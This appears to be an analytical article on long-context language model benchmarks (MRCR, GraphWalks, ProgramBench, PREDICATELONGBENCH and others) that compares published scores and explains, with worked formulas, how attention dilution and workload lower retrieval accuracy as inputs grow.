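Published MRCR scores are comparable only if they come from the same test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document on capabilities and safety released with the model), Anthropic specifies the second version of the test, with a correction OpenAI made on 5 December 2025, and eight needles, the hardest setting. Its "1M" range covers inputs of 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, also reports scores for version 2 with eight needles. Its longest range, labeled 512K to 1M, matches Anthropic's, since 512 times 1,024 is about 524,000.

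In the shorter ranges, Opus 4.6's 91.9 and GPT-6 Astra's 100.0 come from inputs of different lengths. Anthropic's "256K" range covers inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, while OpenAI's next range down covers 256K to 512K.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* uses OpenAI's two ranges but labels the test only "MRCR". The test is presumably version 2 with eight needles, because the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to those OpenAI published for that version. A few of the other figures come from secondary sources: the GPT-5.4 result is from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March; the Opus 4.7 results are from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026); and the GPT-5.5 result is from CodingFleet (2026), a vendor's blog and the weakest of these sources.

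| Model | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | | 18.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | | 24.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | | 32.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | | 78.3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 36.6 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | | 32.2 | *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* |
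| GPT-5.5 | | | 74.0 | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | | 66.3 | 55.5 | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | | 98.5 | 98.1 | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about what random picking would give, and it did better on the longer inputs than on the shorter ones, which is a good sign that it did little counting on either. By March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 and GPT-5.4 less than half that, although both accepted a million tokens. In September two models came close to the maximum. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, but the "max reasoning" version, which produced the scores in the table, was to follow later, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Writing about Astra's results on 3 September, the programmer Simon Willison suggested in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI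 "may have vanquished" one of the standing problems with long inputs.

Small gaps in the table mean little. The Gemini figures come from an outside evaluator, Context Arena, whose results can differ from a developer's own. Anthropic's card lists two scores for GPT-5.2 on the 128K–256K range, 63.9 measured by Context Arena and 70.0 reported by OpenAI. That six-point difference is larger than the gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Astra. Anthropic also had to run Opus 4.6 with an internal setting, because its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turned some items into more than the million tokens its public service accepts. On the items that did fit, the score was within one point of the full result.

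The amount of thinking a model does also affects the score. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, and also at its highest effort setting with the model deciding how much to think, where it scored 76.0 in the longest range. OpenAI's table shows the best score at any effort level. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh" and Muse Spark 1.3 at "max", so some of the jump from 55.5 to 98.1 may come from the setting.

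Thinking may also explain why the score in the table falls from 78.3 for Opus 4.6 to 32.2 for Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 got its result with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. CodingFleet attributes the fall to a deliberate trade for honesty. The thinking explanation is more plausible, because a model with room to write can list the tapir poems as it finds them and count them, which turns one hard recall into several easy ones. None of the accounts above reports a run of the two models with equal thinking budgets, which would settle the question.

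If that explains the high scores, they apply to a model that has stopped to search. A model doing other work may do worse when it needs the sixth of eight similar test logs and doesn't count them.

### What a near-perfect score shows

At least two commercial models can recall exact text from inputs of up to a million tokens, even when the input contains seven other near-identical passages. They scored 96 and 98, so their long context windows are more than marketing figures.

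The result is specific to those models and settings. Opus 4.7 also accepts a million tokens, but it scored 32.2. Prices also vary widely. At list prices, an input of 524,000 to a million tokens costs about $5 to $10 with GPT-6 Astra and about $0.65 to $1.25 with Muse Spark 1.3, excluding output.

MRCR also doesn't test the problem NoLiMa raised, which is finding text that shares no words with the question. The question and all eight relevant requests contain the phrase "poem about tapirs", so a model can find the candidates by matching words. Someone who asks an assistant whether a contract lets them leave early may need a clause headed "Termination for convenience", a heading that shares no words with the question, and a model that scores 100 on MRCR could still miss it.

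MRCR tests a skill that matters in long working sessions, which fill up with near-copies such as successive drafts of a file or repeated runs of the same test. A model that returns the fourth version when asked for the sixth will cause real trouble. A reasonable objection is that hardly anyone needs the sixth of eight identical requests, so a test built from stacked distractors has little practical value and a low score is not very worrying. This is a stronger reason to use other tests as well, such as GraphWalks, than to ignore MRCR.

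MRCR also doesn't test whether a model can use what it recalls. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested recall with questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text, and use with questions that required an inference from it. They ran every quiz twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an added instruction not to make anything up and to say so if the text didn't mention the answer. The table gives accuracy with each model's window full, first with the plain prompt and then with the added instruction.

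| Model | Tokens | Stated facts: plain / warning | Inferences: plain / warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% / 97% | 98% / 99% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% / 72% | 88% / 68% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 68% / 67% | 48% / 48% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99% / 97% | 92% / 94% |

Claude-4.5-haiku recalled about two-thirds of the stated facts but drew fewer than half of the inferences, so a recall score alone would overstate how well it handled the novels. Gemini-2.5-flash, a cheap 2025 model, showed no such gap, even at a million tokens. Its result was nearly perfect, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.6 on MRCR, so scores on easy and hard needle tests can differ widely.

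The drop for ChatGPT-5-mini is the paper's best evidence for its claim that many failures come from models not prioritising relevant text that is present. The novel, the facts and the questions were the same in both runs. The model found 89% of the facts with the plain prompt, so for at least 17% of the questions it could find the fact, but the warning made it reply that the text did not mention it. This resembles what happened with Claude 2.1 three years earlier. Users who add such warnings to prevent invented answers may not notice the missed facts, because the warning improved the model's score from 73% to 90% on questions with no answer in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refused every question would score 100% on that measure.

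The warning changed almost nothing for Claude-4.5-haiku, and we can't tell from the scores whether the model failed to find the facts or found them and gave them too little weight. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili say they cannot see inside the commercial models and that their explanation, about how different architectures divide up the work, is only a hypothesis.

They also scattered ten separate facts through the text in nine different patterns, always with the window full. ChatGPT-5-mini got all ten right when they were mostly at the two ends of the text and none right when they bunched around the middle. They calculate that chance would produce such a difference about once in 100,000 times, but this assumes that each answer is independent. The model answers a whole quiz in one reply, so a single refusal could account for all ten failures. This model did worst when the facts were closest together,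 which looks more like the old weakness in the middle than the inability to combine dispersed evidence that they describe. Claude-4.5-haiku fits their description better, because its inferences were right at most 20% of the time even when the facts lay near the two ends, where a pure position effect should not have hurt them.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose these four small, inexpensive models because businesses use them in bulk. Larger models may not fail in these ways. But an organisation that processes thousands of long documents a day probably runs a model closer to Claude-4.5-haiku than to GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, so Astra's score of 96.3 is weak evidence about the answers that organisation gets.

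## Evidence from tasks that need the whole input

Even on MRCR, a model only has to reproduce one passage. To find the most common complaint in a year of customer emails, it has to read every email, decide what each one is about and keep a tally.

When a task needs the whole input, a longer input makes the task harder because the evidence lies further from the question and there is more of it to work through. Only the effect of distance shows whether a model can use text far back in its input, because even a reader with a perfect memory would have to do the extra work.

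Workload alone can produce a steep decline. Suppose a model handles each item correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if all $n$ items are. It then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the model gets 99% of one-item questions right, 37% of hundred-item questions and 5% of three-hundred-item questions, even though each item is equally easy to read.

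Some questions can still be answered correctly despite such errors, though. In *Oolong*, the aggregation benchmark of Bertsch and colleagues, a typical question asks which category of text is most frequent. Suppose 520 of 1,000 texts belong to one category and 480 to the other, and a model has a 5% chance of misclassifying each text. The errors in the two directions mostly cancel, so the model names the larger category correctly about 99.5% of the time, though it gets the exact count right only about 6% of the time. Occasional misclassification is therefore a poor explanation when a model often fails "most frequent" questions, especially since the texts in *Oolong* are easy to classify. It is more likely that the model never classified many of the texts, or lost its tally. Either can happen even when the model has access to every text.

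### GraphWalks

OpenAI's GraphWalks is the test of this kind that developers have reported most often for inputs near a million tokens. The input is a long list of links, called edges, between nodes with random names. A tiny version might look like this:

```
7c -> e4
d2 -> e4
a1 -> 3f
3f -> 90
e4 -> a1
a1 -> 7c
90 -> 5b
3f -> e4
```

In the search task, the model must find the nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. For two steps from a1, it must find the lines that begin with a1, which lead to 3f and 7c, and then the lines that begin with 3f or 7c, which lead to 90 and e4. It can't look for the second set of lines until it has found the first, and it has to notice that two routes lead to e4. In the parents task, the model must find the nodes that link directly to a given node. For e4 these are 7c, d2 and 3f, and the model can find them in one pass by looking for lines that end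 in e4. In the real test, the names are long hexadecimal strings and the list of links fills the context window.

The score is F1, which penalises both missing and surplus names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a + t},$$

where $c$ is the number of correct names in the model's answer, $a$ the number of names it gave and $t$ the number it should have given. If the model returned 3f and 7c along with 90 and e4, it would score $4/6 \approx 0.67$. A model could make that mistake by reading "two steps away" as "up to two steps away", and Anthropic reworded the prompt to ask for nodes at exactly the given depth. It also changed the score for nodes with no parents, where the right answer is an empty list. The published formula gives a correct empty answer 0, and Anthropic gives it 1.

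The system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 has the following scores, multiplied by 100. The Claude figures are averages over five trials.

| Task and input length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 256K | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Search, 1M | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
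| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

The GPT-5.5 figures are OpenAI's own and may not include Anthropic's two changes, so part of the gap between the companies' results could come from differences in scoring. The 1M problems are too long for Anthropic's public service, so customers cannot reproduce those results.

At 256K, Mythos 5 was almost perfect on the parents task. It missed one node in one problem in four of its five runs, and missed nothing in the fifth. On the search task at the same length, it scored about nine points lower. Both tasks use the same kind of list as input, so distance is unlikely to explain the difference. The search task is presumably harder because the model has to take several steps in a row and keep track of which nodes it has already visited.

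The decline from 256K to 1M is harder to interpret because the graph grows with the input, and because even a small distance effect would hurt the search task more than the parents task. The model includes a node four steps away only if it finds four edges in succession. If it finds each edge with probability $r$, it reaches the node with probability $r^4$, so at $r = 0.975$ it misses about a tenth of such nodes.

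Mythos 5's parents score fell by about 2.5% between the two lengths. If each of four steps lost that much, its search score would fall from 91.1 to about 82, which is close to the actual 79.4. Most of the decline would then come from a small loss of recall compounding over the steps. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 predicts a search score of about 43, but it scored 68.1. The parents task seems to pose a separate difficulty for Opus 4.8, perhaps because the model has to list every matching line instead of following just one. The published scores therefore fit a distance explanation for Mythos 5 but not for Opus 4.8, and they don't rule out workload as an explanation for either model.

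The long-context sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, no longer include GraphWalks and report only ProgramBench. The June GraphWalks figures may therefore understate what Claude models can do now, since Anthropic has released upgrades since then, most recently those announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

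In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way, without internet access. More than 247,000 hidden tests across the benchmark check the result. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%. Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding, because a model's sessions can fill the whole million-token window and the work resembles what customers do.

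The benchmark is a weak measure of whether a model uses distant context, however, because coding skill affects the score as much as reading does, and a model can reopen a file instead of remembering it. Anthropic ran a version with five sessions, each of which kept the code written so far but began with an empty context, and Opus 5's score rose from 83% after the first session to 93% after the fifth. In June, a team of five copies of Mythos 5, each with its own context window, scored 7.9 points higher than a single copy. If dividing the work among separate contexts helps, the benchmark can't depend much on holding everything in one context.

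### Adding work without adding length

One way to separate workload from distance is to keep the input the same length and make the task harder. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, did this with lists of words. In their basic task, the model must find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. In the list

> mango fig apple berry cedar delta elm cat

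the answer is "apple berry cedar delta elm". The actual lists consist of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or roughly 128,000 tokens, with exactly one run of five. A second source of words is LongBench v2, a benchmark built on real documents. These inputs reach 365,000 tokens, and the run is six to ten words long.

Jain and Velingker then varied the task in five ways: how much computation it takes to check a candidate, whether there are decoys, how the decoys are arranged, how many words the model must search, and whether finding one example settles the question or the model must rule out all others. They tested three commercial models at two reasoning settings each, and three open models, usually with 100 inputs per version and at most 16,000 tokens of output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the high reasoning setting.

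| Version of the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run of five, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, with the near-misses grouped near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the run of five within one of 20 sublists, with false runs across their boundaries | 1 | 2 | 10 |
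| Find the run in real documents | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Find the longest run in real documents | 20 | 7 | 0 |

Comparing the top two rows best separates the effect of distance from that of workload. The longest run in the random lists is the same planted run of five words, so the correct answer and the input length don't change, but Opus 4.6 fell from 97% to 23%. A model asked to find a run of five can stop when it finds one, while a model asked for the longest run must keep track of the best so far and check the whole list. It also isn't told in advance how long a run to look for, which makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to memory.

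The number of words matters as well as the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker made a version with shorter strings, so that 60,000 words fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, and ran GPT-5.4 on it with a much larger output limit of 128,000 tokens. The model had found 92% of the runs with 26,000 words, but it found only 10% with 60,000. If the chance of a mistake were the same for every word, 2.3 times as many words would have reduced 92% to about 83%. Something more like a threshold seems to be involved. Jain and Velingker identify the output limit as a likely one, because the main cause of failure across models was running out of output tokens before reaching an answer.

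GPT-5.4 scored 62% on the basic task with 16,000 output tokens and 92% with 128,000. The text was just as far away in both cases, so the 30-point difference came from the output limit. Turning reasoning off reduced Opus 4.6 from 97% to 25% and GPT-5.4 from 62% to 2%. But GPT-5.4 scored lower on the harder variants than on the basic task at every output limit. Jain and Velingker also took five questions on which Opus 4.6 had run out of tokens and allowed it 64,000. It ran out again on some, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

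The open models' visible reasoning shows two ways of failing. Sometimes a model found the right place in the list but became unsure and repeated the same line over and over, so it had reached the distant text but did not act on it. At other times a model considered various places and then copied out long stretches of the list word for word, presumably to bring the words closer. This copying uses up its output allowance.

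The computation axis compares alphabetical order, which requires checking pairs of neighbouring words, with tests that apply to one word at a time, such as whether it contains certain letters. The single-word version was easier for most models. GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93%, and even Qwen 3.5, an open model that found none of the alphabetical runs, scored 45%. Opus 4.6 scored only 87%, but all of its failures were refusals. Jain and Velingker also asked for every matching sequence instead of any one, although there was still only one to find. Accuracy fell sharply only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 59%, and for the open model MiniMax 2.7, from 50% to 30%, although they write that most models lost a lot of accuracy. GPT-5.4 lost two points. So requiring an exhaustive check does not always reduce accuracy much, and the reduction seems to depend on how hard each check is.

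### Near-misses, scattered and grouped

The near-misses are runs with one pair of neighbouring words in the middle swapped, such as "apple cedar berry delta elm". Scattering eight of them through the list reduced all three commercial models to 2% or less. Grouping the same eight near the answer raised every model's score above its level with no near-misses, in some cases slightly and in others by a wide margin. Since both versions have the same length and number of near-misses, Jain and Velingker conclude that the scattering causes the difficulty. They suspect that a cluster of nearly ordered words stands out from the random ones, so a model can go straight to that region and compare the candidates there.

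That is plausible, and it would also explain why decoys improved the score, since a cluster of them shows the model where to look. It also means that grouping the evidence changes the workload, because the model has one region to examine instead of nine spread over 26,000 words. The comparison shows that spread-out evidence is harder to combine, as Qin and colleagues also found, but it doesn't show that any single piece was too far from the question to read.

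The collapse with scattered near-misses is also larger than expected, because a random list should already contain many of them. Five different words can stand in 120 possible orders, and two of those are alphabetical except for one swap among the middle three words. A random list of 26,000 words should therefore contain about 430 such near-misses by chance, yet adding eight more took Opus 4.6 from 97% to 1%. Some other difference between the two versions may be responsible, such as how the decoys were built or what the prompt told the model to watch for. Until the drop is explained, the near-zero scores in that row are weaker evidence than those for the longest run, where the source of the extra work is clear. The same decoys lowered scores much less in the real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

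These results also suggest that a good needle score is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 on MRCR at 128K–256K, but on inputs of about the same length it almost never found an ordered run among eight near-misses. The conditions differed, because Jain and Velingker capped its whole output at a quarter of the thinking tokens that Anthropic allowed it on MRCR. Even so, a buyer who took 91.9 to mean that the model handles 128,000 tokens well would be surprised by its results on the alphabetical lists. At greater length, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 on MRCR in the longest range and 45.4 on the GraphWalks search. The scales differ, so the gap between those two scores means little in itself, but neither score could be predicted from the other.

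All the models in this study have successors, and a current model with a large thinking budget would probably score much higher on several rows. The comparisons between rows are more likely to last than the scores, because they show which changes made the task harder for the same model.

### Sequences of observations

*MMReD* (Kurkin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of text and images that increases the number of observations a model has to combine. Its 24 tasks range from ordinary passkey retrieval to tasks in which every part of the input matters equally. Every model tested became less accurate as the input grew, and on certain tasks even the leading reasoning models scored 0% at the maximum length of 128 observations.

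A list of 128 items is short compared with a graph of thousands of edges, so a score of zero on the list suggests that models can fail to combine evidence long before they fill their context windows. Kurkin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the tasks, once with worked examples and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Neither approach generalized well to longer inputs.

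They take this as a sign of an inherent limitation in current architectures. The evidence is compatible with that but doesn't establish it. Adding observations increases the number of steps as well as the distance, and a model could learn a procedure that works for 30 items but fails at 128 because the model loses track of which step it is on. Jain and Velingker's experiment with output limits is a reason for caution, since a model that looked incapable at one limit did well at another with the same architecture.

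### Distance or workload?

None of these tests has a proper short-input control, because shortening the input also removes some of the work. Jain and Velingker kept most of their inputs near 128,000 tokens, which is the right design for measuring workload but doesn't show how well the same models would do on a list of a thousand words. Scores were lower on their real documents, which are longer than their random lists, but the words and the length of the target run also differed.

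Jain and Velingker mention that HELMET, a benchmark focused on realistic tasks, lets a tester choose any input length, as RULER does. Testing at several lengths shows how fast a score falls as the input grows, but it isolates the effect of distance only if the amount of work stays the same. That is nearly true of a question about one planted fact, but not of counting words across the whole input, which takes more work as the input grows.

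The padding experiments of Du and colleagues do hold the amount of work constant, and they point to a distance effect. But the clearest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller than the commercial models above, and no study described here tests both padding and extra work on the same strong model. We therefore cannot tell how much of a drop like Mythos 5's, from 91.1 to 79.4, comes from distance and how much from extra work.

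GraphWalks could be adapted to test whether the bigger search or the greater distance lowers scores at 1M tokens. A tester could keep the graphs and questions from the 256K-token problems and pad the input to a million tokens with unrelated text. If Mythos 5 still scored about 91, the fall to 79.4 on the ordinary 1M problems would come from the bigger search, whereas a score of about 79 would point to distance. Another version could pad with edges that the search never reaches, like the line from d2 in the small example above. These add no steps to the search but look like the edges that matter, so any further drop would measure how much similar-looking text interferes.

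Which remedies are worth trying depends on whether the main problem is workload or distance. If it is workload, more thinking tokens should help, as they did for GPT-5.4, and so should handing the work to a program. A few lines of code can search a graph or find the longest ordered run without error. Code helps less with the customer emails, because the model still has to judge what each one is about. If the main problem is distance, extra thinking helps only as far as the model can retrieve the right lines, and the remedy has to change how the model stores or looks up what it has read.

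## Why attention can lose a relevant passage as the input grows

Because attention weights add up to 1, a relevant token can lose attention as the input gains tokens with similar scores, even if its own score stays the same. Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution. They derived how small the token's share of attention can become and tested whether accuracy falls as that share shrinks.

### How small the share can get

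Suppose the relevant token has the score $z^*$, and $m$ irrelevant tokens score no more than $D$ below it. Each of those tokens adds at least $e^{z^*-D}$ to the sum in the denominator, so the relevant token's share is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{e^{z^*}}{e^{z^*}+\sum_{j \neq *} e^{z_j}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{z^*}}{e^{z^*}+m\,e^{z^*-D}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-D}}.$$

If 100,000 irrelevant tokens have scores within 5 units of the relevant token's, $m\,e^{-D}$ is about 674, and the relevant token gets at most about 0.15% of the attention. This can happen even when the relevant token has the highest score in the whole input and up to 148 times the weight of any other token. The table gives the largest possible share for other cases.

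| Irrelevant tokens | All within 5 units | All within 10 units | All within 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 95.7% | 99.97% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |

The same algebra gives the margin that keeps the share high. If every other token in an input of $T$ tokens scores at least $\gamma$ below the relevant one, the share is at least $1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\gamma})$. For a share of 90%, it is enough that

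$$\gamma \ge \ln\big(9\,(T-1)\big),$$

which is about 9.1 for a thousand tokens and 16.0 for a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the margin. A head that keeps a margin of 9.1 while the input grows to a million tokens could see its share fall from 90% to 0.9%.

These results are correct but limited. They concern a single attention head, and a model has hundreds. The margin is what a head needs in the worst case, when every irrelevant token scores as high as the margin allows. In most text, irrelevant tokens score much lower. The argument also assumes a fixed query, but a model gets a new query with each token it writes. Finally, the required margin grows only logarithmically with input length. Multiplying all the scores by 1.76 raises a margin of 9.1 to 16.0, so the results don't rule out a model learning to search a million tokens.

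*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) focuses instead on the single highest-scoring irrelevant token. The more irrelevant tokens there are, the higher the top score among them is likely to be. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of a thousand lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9. In this account, dilution is a second way to fail, when no single token dominates.

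### How close irrelevant text comes

The size of this effect depends on the attention scores in real models. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured them in the Llama-3.1-8B heads that do most of the retrieval. A passage containing the answer scored 7 to 10 units above a repeated filler sentence about grass and sky, but only 2 to 3 units above Wikipedia passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. On average, the on-topic passages without the answer scored 5.83 units above the filler, so one token of them competes about as strongly as 340 tokens of filler.

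If an answer passage of 125 tokens sits among 128,000 tokens of filler, and its attention score is 8.5 higher than the filler's, it gets about 83% of the attention. If a tenth of the other tokens are on-topic text, which the passage outscores by only 2.5, its share falls to about 10%. If all of them are, it falls to about 1%. These figures are rough because they give every token the average score for its type. In the three models that Gao and colleagues tested at 128,000 tokens, the first misleading passages also caused a disproportionate share of the drop in accuracy. On one set of questions, the first tenth of misleading passages caused 58% of the total loss for Qwen2.5-7B.

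Input length still affected accuracy when misleading passages were present. Gao and colleagues shortened inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the proportion of misleading text the same, and accuracy rose, as expected if longer inputs dilute attention.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) more sharply separated the effect of input length from that of competing text. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly when the rest of the input was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When the rest consisted of statements in the same form as the hidden one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

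The second figure overstates the case for dilution. Many of the added statements gave the river a different code (around 50 at 32,000 tokens), and nothing marked which was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Liu could separate these contradictions from statements about other things in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, where the statements about other things did almost no harm. Attention to the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss across all inputs of this length, but only 2% to 10% across those without contradictions.

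Liu's experiment also weakens the evidence from Du and colleagues' masked-filler test that distance alone hurts performance. On the river task at 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by about 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which never occurs in training, and the gap itself may cause the drop. Visible blank space did lower the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, so distance or padding may still matter for reasoning.

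Attention can stay concentrated and still miss the relevant passage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models of 345 million parameters on 8,000-token inputs and tested them on much longer ones. In two of the designs, NSA and HiLS, each query attends to only a fixed number of blocks of text, and the spread of attention changed little as the input grew to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, HiLS found a single needle every time, but NSA found it only 9% of the time because its selector no longer ranked the block with the needle first. For ordinary full attention, scaling up the queries with the logarithm of the input length widened the gaps between attention scores and restored part of the lost retrieval.

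Sharpening attention in a trained model can also reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues divided the attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9, which widens every margin between scores by 11%, and accuracy dropped at every proportion of misleading text. They suggest that the rest of the network had adapted to the original scores.

### Two tests with the evidence fixed

Bansal and colleagues tested dilution on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they planted a one-line bug in the code of OLMo, an open-source language model, described the symptom and asked for the bug's file and line. In the other they generated a log of bank transfers with one error, such as a wrong sum or a payment applied twice, and asked for the type of error and the transaction. They kept the error the same while increasing the amount of surrounding code or the number of transfers.

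Accuracy without thinking fell sharply in both tests as the input grew. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy with thinking and the share of attention that went to the evidence.

| Test | Input tokens | Accuracy | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in code | 512 | 50.0% | 0.64 |
| | 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 |
| | 7,450 | 17.2% | 0.26 |
| | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Error in transaction log | 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 |
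| | 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 |
| | 5,120 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| | 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 |

Accuracy and attention to the relevant passage fall together, as dilution predicts, but both could also fall if some other difficulty made the model worse at locating the passage. The best evidence for a causal link is that the remedy Bansal and colleagues propose, which updates only the weights that produce the queries, raised both on the longer inputs.

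The transaction log test does not isolate the effect of length, because the model has to check each transfer to find a wrong sum, and a longer log has more transfers to check. The code test is better because the description of the bug tells the model what to look for, although the added code also contains more lines that could plausibly be the bug.

The attention figures are also surprisingly high. Bansal and colleagues say their average of 0.64 covers all layers and heads, which is hard to believe because Liu found shares of only 0.51 to 0.77 in short inputs for the eight heads that attended to the evidence most. The downward trend is probably more reliable than the levels.

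### The few heads that retrieve

Most attention heads play little part in recall. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran needle tests on four families of models and recorded which token each head attended to most as the model wrote each token of the answer. A head scored a point if that token was in the needle and matched the one the model was writing. A head that did this for nine of ten needle tokens would score 0.9.

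Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. When they switched off the top 50, about 5% of all heads, every model's needle score fell below 50, while switching off random heads lowered it much less. With the retrieval heads off, one model still wrote a fluent sentence about what to do in San Francisco, but it recommended the beach instead of the sandwich in Dolores Park. Base models trained on short inputs already had these heads, and they kept using the same ones after further training on long inputs.

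The effect also holds on longer inputs. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used 8,000-token inputs to identify the retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. Switching off those heads left text retrieval at 9.1% on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens.

Dilution therefore matters mainly in a few heads, and an average over all heads is a poor measure of it. Which heads count as relevant depends on the definition. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that Wu and colleagues' score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning. A model presumably needs those heads when the question and the passage share no words.

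This is the main reason to be careful with *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026), which concludes that the rate at which attention decays with distance does not predict retrieval accuracy. Dangal and Shakya averaged attention over all layers and heads, at distances of 5 to 100 tokens, in small models without chat training. They then placed four similar facts in a text and counted how often the model ranked the right name above the other three.

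| Model | Fall in attention, 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first, fact 10 tokens back | Same, 80 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

At 80 tokens, the model whose attention decayed least retrieved best and the one whose attention decayed most retrieved worst. This is what decay would predict, although Dangal and Shakya read the comparison between LLaMA and OPT as going against it. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between decay and retrieval, but these results don't refute one.

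The study's better evidence is that LLaMA and OPT both retrieved the fact more accurately as it moved further back, even though average attention fell. Moving the fact also changed the spacing between facts, which may explain some of the improvement. In another test, increasing attention to function words and punctuation by 16% to 24% gave no net benefit. This is weak evidence about dilution, because the extra attention went to words like "of" and "the" instead of the relevant fact, and 100 tokens is a very short distance. The study shows that average attention is a poor measure of what a model can retrieve.

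### Whether thinking tokens help

In Bansal and colleagues' two tests, thinking helped Qwen3-4B on short inputs but made little difference on the longest ones. They argue that this follows from dilution. A thinking token gathers information with the same weights as any other token, and it receives a mix of stored values in proportion to their attention shares. If the relevant passage gets 0.15% of the attention, 99.85% of the mix comes from elsewhere, and generating more tokens that attend to the passage just as weakly adds nothing.

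Yu, Huang and colleagues (*Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4o a list of 100 keys, each paired with a number, and asked for the key whose number fell within a given range.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38% | 12 |
| Think step by step, but don't check every item | 47% | 340 |
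| Check every item one by one | 100% | 1,500 |

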